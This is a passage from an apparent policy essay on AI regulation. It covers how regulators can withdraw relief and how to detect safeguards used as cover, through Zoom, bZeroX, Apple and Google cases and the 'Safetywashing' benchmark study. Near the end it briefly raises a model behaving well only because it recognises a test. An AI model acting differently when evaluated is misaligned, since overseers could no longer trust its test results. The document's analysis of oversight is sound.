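An expiry date prompts Congress to look at the evidence again, but since Congress often fails to act, it is safer to put the date on the relief developers receive than on the oversight. Roll Call (2026) reports that the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have displaced state laws for three years. If Congress then did nothing, the states would get their powers back, much as the SEC's crypto exemptions lapse after five years. ARI's plan would instead end the whole federal regime, including its oversight, after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

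Inspectors need access to whatever would reveal a failure. Larkfield's published framework would look the same if the filter broke, but its logs would show a sudden drop in blocked requests. ARI wants standing teams of examiners like those the Federal Reserve keeps at the largest banks. Amodei's evaluators would have similar access, but someone would still need the legal power to act on what they found.

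Finally, the regulator must be able to withdraw relief quickly from one company at a time. Larkfield could lose its lighter inspections until it had repaired the filter and shown that the repair worked, without any penalty for its competitors. A company that loses relief must also still be subject to some rule, as Aristotle's members were when the FTC's rule applied to them again. A federal law that displaces state rules would need to restore those rules for any company that loses its relief.

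## Recognising when a safeguard is used as cover

Any law that rewards safeguards gives developers a reason to exaggerate them. Some make false claims, such as advertising encryption that a product does not have. Some cite a real safeguard for a purpose it does not serve, such as using good privacy protection to argue that competition law should not apply to them. Others sincerely believe a claim that turns out to be wrong.

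A regulator should refuse relief in all these cases, because the safeguard does not do what would justify relief. A company that lied also deserves a penalty and closer inspection. A company that made an honest mistake has to correct it, but punishing the company harshly would encourage others to hide their mistakes. A real safeguard that serves the wrong purpose is usually worth keeping.

An investigator can show that a claim is false by comparing it with the system as built. Proving dishonesty also takes evidence of what the company knew at the time, such as design documents or internal messages. Testing will not reveal that a safeguard serves the wrong purpose, so the investigator has to ask which risk it reduces and who gains from the way it works. A company shows its sincerity mostly by what it does after it discovers a mistake. Anthropic itself disclosed the eleven-month gap in its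 filters, which suggests an honest error, although a company may also disclose a fault because it expects someone else to find it.

### Zoom's claim about encryption

From at least 2016, the videoconferencing company Zoom advertised "end-to-end, 256-bit encryption". In an end-to-end system, only the people in a conversation hold the keys that unscramble it, so the company running the service cannot listen. In November 2020 the FTC alleged that Zoom had kept keys that could have given it access to customers' meetings, and that some of its encryption was weaker than promised. The first allegation is more serious because a longer key is harder to guess but offers no protection from a company that already has it.

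Zoom said on its website, in its app and in blog posts that it offered end-to-end encryption, and repeated this to customers who asked about security, according to Alston & Bird (2020). In April 2020 it acknowledged that its services generally couldn't provide it, but said it had never meant to deceive anyone and had used the term differently from most people. That is possible, since an engineer might think of Zoom's own server as one of the "ends". But customers relied on the ordinary meaning, and Zoom knew who held the keys. Its different use of the term might make it less to blame, but the claim was still false.

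Confusion over a term cannot explain another of the FTC's allegations. In July 2018, while advertising its own safeguards, Zoom secretly installed software on Mac computers that bypassed one of Apple's, a warning in the Safari browser, so that a link could put someone straight into a video meeting. The software stayed on the computer after the user deleted Zoom, and could reinstall the app. Apple removed it a year later.

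The settlement prohibited Zoom from misrepresenting its security and required an independent assessment every two years by an assessor subject to FTC approval. Zoom also had to ensure that its updates did not interfere with other companies' security features. The commissioners approved the settlement three to two. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that the settlement offered injured customers no remedy.

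The law firm ZwillGen points out that the FTC alleged no data breach or other tangible harm, and suspects that the agency acted mainly because Zoom had grown so fast. The FTC says Zoom's user base rose from 10 million to 300 million in the first months of the pandemic. The lack of a known breach matters to the size of a penalty, but not to whether Zoom told the truth. People who discussed their health or finances on Zoom took a risk they did not know about, whether or not anyone listened.

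### bZeroX's move to a decentralized organisation

Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner founded bZeroX, which ran a DeFi protocol for betting on crypto prices with borrowed money. A trader deposited collateral, and smart contracts borrowed one asset from a shared pool and exchanged it for another. With a fivefold position, a 10% rise or fall in the price of ether brought a gain or loss of about 50%.

American law generally requires a platform that offers such bets to ordinary customers to register with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), and the firm that takes the orders must check its customers' identities. bZeroX did not register, and it advertised the lack of identity checks as an advantage. It also told customers that it did not take custody of their assets. But the CFTC's *In the Matter of bZeroX, LLC; Tom Bean; and Kyle Kistner*, an order from September 2022, describes administrator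 keys that let the founders rewrite the contracts, stop withdrawals and move the funds. They had used the keys several times to suspend trading and withdrawals after alleged thefts.

In August 2021 bZeroX handed control of its protocol to a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), a group whose members vote with tokens on how to run it. Kistner gave the reason on a public call: when regulators asked the founders to comply, there would be "nothing we can really do because we've given it all to the community".

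The community could have voted to check customers' identities, just as it voted on other matters. A day after the handover, the founders proposed a budget for marketing, development and legal costs. The token holders approved it, and the DAO paid some of the bills from its treasury. In December the token holders voted to compensate members who had lost money in an alleged theft, and renamed the organisation Ooki DAO.

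bZeroX and its founders settled with the CFTC for $250,000, without admitting or denying its findings, and agreed to stop taking part in the DAO. The CFTC sued the DAO at the same time. In its announcement, the CFTC said that the founders had promoted the new arrangement as "enforcement-proof". This was the agency's paraphrase, and Kistner's recorded words are better evidence.

The DAO never appeared in court, so Judge William Orrick ruled against it by default in June 2023 (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment*, 2023). He held that the DAO was an unincorporated association and therefore a "person" that the CFTC could sue, and he ordered it to pay $643,542 and stop breaking the law. According to the CFTC (2023), the order also required the companies hosting the DAO's website to take it down.

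Orrick wrote that bZeroX had transferred control "apparently for the express purpose of avoiding regulation". He used this motive to decide that the violations would probably continue without an injunction. He did not need it to find the DAO liable, because he had already concluded that the token holders controlled the keys. Tornado Cash's founders gave up the power to change their pools. If the token holders had similarly destroyed the keys, Kistner's prediction could have come true for the contracts, whatever his reasons.

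The ruling has limits as a precedent. No defendant appeared in court, so Orrick had to assume that the CFTC's factual allegations were true, though four industry groups did argue about the law. He also wrote that the founders had admitted to running the platform unlawfully, but their settlement expressly avoided that admission. Skadden (2022) objected that the CFTC's theory could apply to many if not all DAOs, because it did not distinguish between kinds of vote. Under that theory, someone who voted once on a minor matter could be personally liable for everything the organisation did.

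Developers can also overstate decentralization without planning to evade anyone. *DeFi Risks and the Decentralisation Illusion* (Aramonte, Huang and Schrimpf, BIS, 2021) argues that some centralization is unavoidable. Nobody can write a contract that covers every future event, so someone has to be able to decide what to do when the unexpected happens. Voting power also tends to become concentrated, because early investors and developers receive many of the tokens. The argument applies well to a lending or trading protocol that needs regular adjustment, but less well to a simple contract that nobody can change. A regulator who is told that nobody is in charge should therefore ask who handled the last emergency. At bZeroX, the founders handled emergencies before the handover and the token holders did afterwards.

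### Apple's App Tracking Transparency

Apple gives every iPhone an advertising identifier, a code that lets advertisers recognise the same phone in different companies' apps. Since April 2021, under a system called App Tracking Transparency, an app has needed the user's permission to read the code.

Apple's tracking protection does protect users. Dachwitz (2026), in *Apple muss Tracking-Schutz anpassen*, calls it a milestone and describes how apps share users' data with large numbers of advertising companies. Billions of precise location records from German phones have ended up with data brokers. Facebook's owner, Meta, expected to lose $10 billion in revenue in the protection's first year. After the launch, only 11% to 15% of users reportedly gave permission to be tracked, according to PPC Land's *Apple faces four month deadline to redesign ATT prompt in Germany* (2026).

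Apple also sells advertising, but it uses data from its own services instead of the identifier, so it asks for permission with a different message. Publishers and advertisers complained that Apple was using privacy to handicap its competitors.

France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, fined Apple €150 million on 31 March 2025 over the message asking users for permission to track them. In *Targeted advertising*, the authority accepted that Apple's aim was legitimate but found its method neither necessary nor proportionate. Permission given through Apple's message did not satisfy French privacy law, so publishers had to ask again with their own message. Users had to agree twice to allow tracking but only had to refuse once. If 60% of users would accept each message and their answers were independent, only 36% would accept both. Real answers are probably related, so the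 loss would be smaller. Apple did not ask users of its own apps for permission until a later version of its software, and then asked only once.

The most persuasive evidence came from the CNIL, the privacy regulator. It told the competition authority that, with a few changes, Apple could collect legally valid consent in a single message without weakening the protection. So protecting privacy did not require asking users twice. Small publishers suffered most because, unlike Meta and Google, they had little data of their own.

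Italy followed, fining Apple €98.6 million in December 2025. The Italian Competition Authority (2025) likewise found that Apple could have protected users just as well by letting developers obtain consent in one step. The law firm Portolano Cavallo's *Italian competition authority fines big tech €98.6 million for exploitative abuse* reports that the authority thought Apple gained more valuable data than other developers, which benefited its own advertising business.

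Apple told the German authority that the system protects privacy beyond what the law requires and helps Apple compete on privacy. It said it would appeal against the Italian decision, according to TechCentral.ie's *Italy fines Apple nearly €100m over app privacy feature* (2025). Its French appeal was still undecided in April 2026, according to *Apple fined €150M over App Tracking Transparency*, an entry in an online list of fines.

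Some of the suspicion about Apple's motives has weak support. Apple often takes a commission when users pay for apps but generally gets no share of an app's advertising revenue, so it could gain if publishers started charging. But a four-year study by Reinhold Kesler, which PPC Land describes, found that the system made an app only 0.071 percentage points more likely to charge an upfront price, or about seven apps in 10,000.

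The German case ended in August 2026 without a fine or a finding that Apple had broken the law. The authority, the Bundeskartellamt, agreed that Apple may protect its users more than the law requires. Its preliminary objection was that Apple's message for other companies' apps steered people towards refusing, with a warning hand and the word "tracking", while the message for its own advertising steered them towards accepting. Apple promised to remove the hand and the word, make the two messages more alike, and let publishers combine the permission requests. It will also give publishers up to 4,000 characters to explain why they want the data. An independent trustee will monitor the changes for seven years.

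Reuters' *Apple to change app data consent rules, German regulator says* reports that Apple still maintained that the existing message was clear and effective and said that German data protection authorities agreed. The promises bind Apple only in Germany, but according to the same report the changes will apply in almost all EU countries.

Users may not benefit. *Kartellamt verpflichtet Apple zu manipulativem Design* (Reuter, 2026), a commentary on the German news site netzpolitik.org, argues that the authority has weakened a good protection at users' expense. The criticism is fair when applied to the longer text, which gives publishers room to wear people down. It is less convincing when applied to the single request, which the French and Italian authorities considered just as protective. In Britain, a former antitrust director has brought a $2.7 billion class action over the system, according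 to AppleInsider's *Apple sued over App Tracking Transparency in $2.7 billion class action* (2026).

The French reasoning about Apple is useful in other cases because a regulator can apply it without knowing what the company intended. The regulator can ask whether a design change would remove the harm to competitors and leave the protection intact. If it would, the safeguard cannot justify that part of the design.

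### Google's Privacy Sandbox

Google planned a similar change to its Chrome browser. It intended to replace third-party cookies, small files that let an advertising company recognise the same browser on many websites, with a set of tools called the Privacy Sandbox. With one of these tools, Topics, Chrome itself would record a user's interests and share some of them with advertisers.

Google owns the browser and sells advertising, so the plan raised the same suspicion as Apple's. But the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) became involved before Google removed the cookies. In February 2022 it accepted legally binding commitments under which it said it would oversee the design, development and implementation of the new tools (CMA, 2022).

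The CMA concluded that the suspicion was reasonable. It said that the original plan could have weakened competition in digital advertising without its oversight, and that the commitments ensured Google did not design the tools to favor its own services (CMA, 2025). Nobody can know what Google would have done without the commitments. The oversight also affected the timetable. In 2022 Google postponed removing the cookies until late 2024 to allow more testing, and in April 2024 it postponed the removal again to early 2025, subject to the CMA's approval (Fortune, 2024).

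In July 2024 Google decided to keep the cookies after all and give users a choice. The CMA consulted the industry and found that its competition concerns remained, according to Clifford Chance's *UK competition authority releases Google Privacy Sandbox commitments* (2025). In April 2025 Google dropped the separate choice message. Because the cookies were staying, the CMA's concerns no longer applied, and it released Google from the commitments on 17 October 2025.

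The same day, Google announced that it would retire most of the tools, including Topics, citing "low levels of adoption" (PPC Land, *Chrome kills most Privacy Sandbox technologies after adoption fails*, 2025). *The Rise and Fall of Google's Privacy Sandbox* (Grib, Verna and colleagues, 2026) reports that the project had lasted nearly five years. Low adoption does not prove that the tools were technically bad, because advertisers had little reason to adopt them once the cookies were staying. The CMA ended its oversight because Google had abandoned the plan, so the release did not certify that the tools were good.

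Of the cases here, this one looks most like a sincere claim that turned out wrong. Google accepted binding supervision, let outsiders test the tools, and withdrew them when few companies wanted them. But the CMA was already investigating Google, which gave it a strong reason to cooperate, so its conduct does not prove what it intended at the start.

The supervision protected competitors, but users did not get the privacy improvement Google had promised. AdExchanger's *The CMA wants updated Privacy Sandbox commitments from Google by next month* reports that Britain's privacy regulator was unhappy that the cookies would stay. Apple's users had several years of stronger protection while competition authorities investigated. Checking a safeguard before launch avoids harm that is hard to undo, but it can also delay a useful one or contribute to its abandonment.

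### Symbolic compliance and safetywashing

A safeguard can become a substitute for its purpose even if nobody means to deceive. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to civil rights laws that banned discrimination without saying exactly what compliance required. Many employers created equal opportunity offices, written policies and complaint procedures. Some of these worked and others were largely symbolic, but over time judges began to treat their existence as evidence that an employer was fair.

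Edelman and her colleagues tested this in *When Organizations Rule* (2011), using a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. They recorded whether judges mentioned such structures, considered them relevant, and deferred to them without asking whether they worked. Deference increased significantly over the period. It was most likely when the plaintiff had little power or when the judge had to rule on something hard to observe, which is a constant problem for software regulators.

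Ari Waldman, a law professor, applied the idea to privacy in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020). He argued that companies were responding to privacy law with policies, impact assessments, training and audit trails, and that these were starting to count as compliance even when products still exposed people's data. TRUSTe's missed reviews fit this account, since a seal stayed on websites that nobody had checked that year. Paperwork is still useful, because an impact assessment can reveal a problem and inspectors need records. The research is a reason to check whether these procedures change the product, but it doesn't justify abolishing them.

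In AI, a benchmark score can become a symbol of the same kind. Richard Ren and colleagues examined this in *Safetywashing* (2024). The title means presenting progress in general ability as progress in safety. They combined dozens of models' results on standard tests of abilities such as reasoning and knowledge into one ability score per model, which captured about three-quarters of the variation in the results. They then compared the models' ranking by ability with their ranking on each safety test.

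The comparison used a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. Suppose four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on ability and 1, 2, 4, 3 on safety. The last two models differ by one place each, so the squared differences add up to 2, and the correlation is

1 − (6 × 2) / (4 × (4² − 1)) = 0.8

Ren and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.8 between models' general capabilities and their scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. A developer that announced a better TruthfulQA score might therefore mainly be reporting that its model had become more capable. Other tests gave different results. For example, more capable models generally looked more dangerous on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons.

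A safety test whose scores correlate highly with capability can still be useful, because a more capable model may really make fewer false statements. But the score is poor evidence that a particular safeguard works, since the model might have improved as much without it. The figures are for models from 2024 and earlier, which today's models far surpass. Researchers could easily repeat the comparison on newer models, but it would not show whether a model behaved well only because it recognised the test.

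### Interests on both sides

A developer's self-interest does not make its argument false. Apple may have benefited from App Tracking Transparency, but the system also kept users' data from companies they did not want to share it with. Developers would build very few safeguards if they could rely only on those that did not benefit them.

Opponents of a safeguard or of relief have interests too. Citadel Securities opposed broad exemptions for venues that could compete with it. The German complaint against Apple came from press and advertising associations, one of which has Meta as a member. The day after the decision was announced, ZAW (2026), one of the associations, said the decision gave companies a substantial basis for damages claims. The Movement for an Open Web, which had complained about the Privacy Sandbox, called its end a victory, according to MediaPost's *Google 'Released' From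 CMA Privacy Sandbox Commitments*.

These interests do not show who is right either. The most useful witnesses in the Apple cases were the privacy regulators, who gained nothing from advertising. The CNIL supported the protection but rejected the double request, so its evidence counted against both sides. According to PPC Land, the German authorities welcomed Apple's system, partly because some publishers break privacy law, but did not think the law required it.

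### Signs to look for

The signs below are reasons to investigate, and each has a possible innocent explanation that the developer should have a chance to prove.

| Sign | Where it appeared | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The product cannot do what the advertising promises | Zoom promised end-to-end encryption but kept the keys | The people who wrote the advertising misunderstood the design |
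| Control changes hands, but the same powers remain | Token holders received bZeroX's administrator keys and ran the protocol as before | The handover is a first step towards giving up the keys |
| The developer presents being unable to comply as an advantage | Kistner's explanation of the move to a DAO | The design also protects users, and the speaker was boasting |
| A company's safeguard restricts competitors more than itself | Apple required a stricter message for other companies' apps | The company's own product creates less risk |
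| A small change would remove the harm and keep the protection | The CNIL thought Apple could combine the two requests | The change is harder or riskier than it looks |
| A safety score rises along with general ability | TruthfulQA in the study by Ren and colleagues | More capable models really are safer in this respect |

Two of these signs together are much stronger evidence than one. Kistner's remark alone could have been bravado, but the DAO also kept every power that bZeroX had used. A regulator can test the innocent explanation by asking for something that would be easy to do if it were true. A DAO that intended to give up its keys could set a public date for destroying them, and a company whose advertising was an honest mistake could correct it the same day.

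Timing can also help show whether a safeguard is being used as cover. A developer that changes a promise just before it would become hard to keep deserves more suspicion than one that changes it after a failed test. This is one reason Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to pause drew so much criticism. Dated copies of every earlier version would let a regulator tell which happened.
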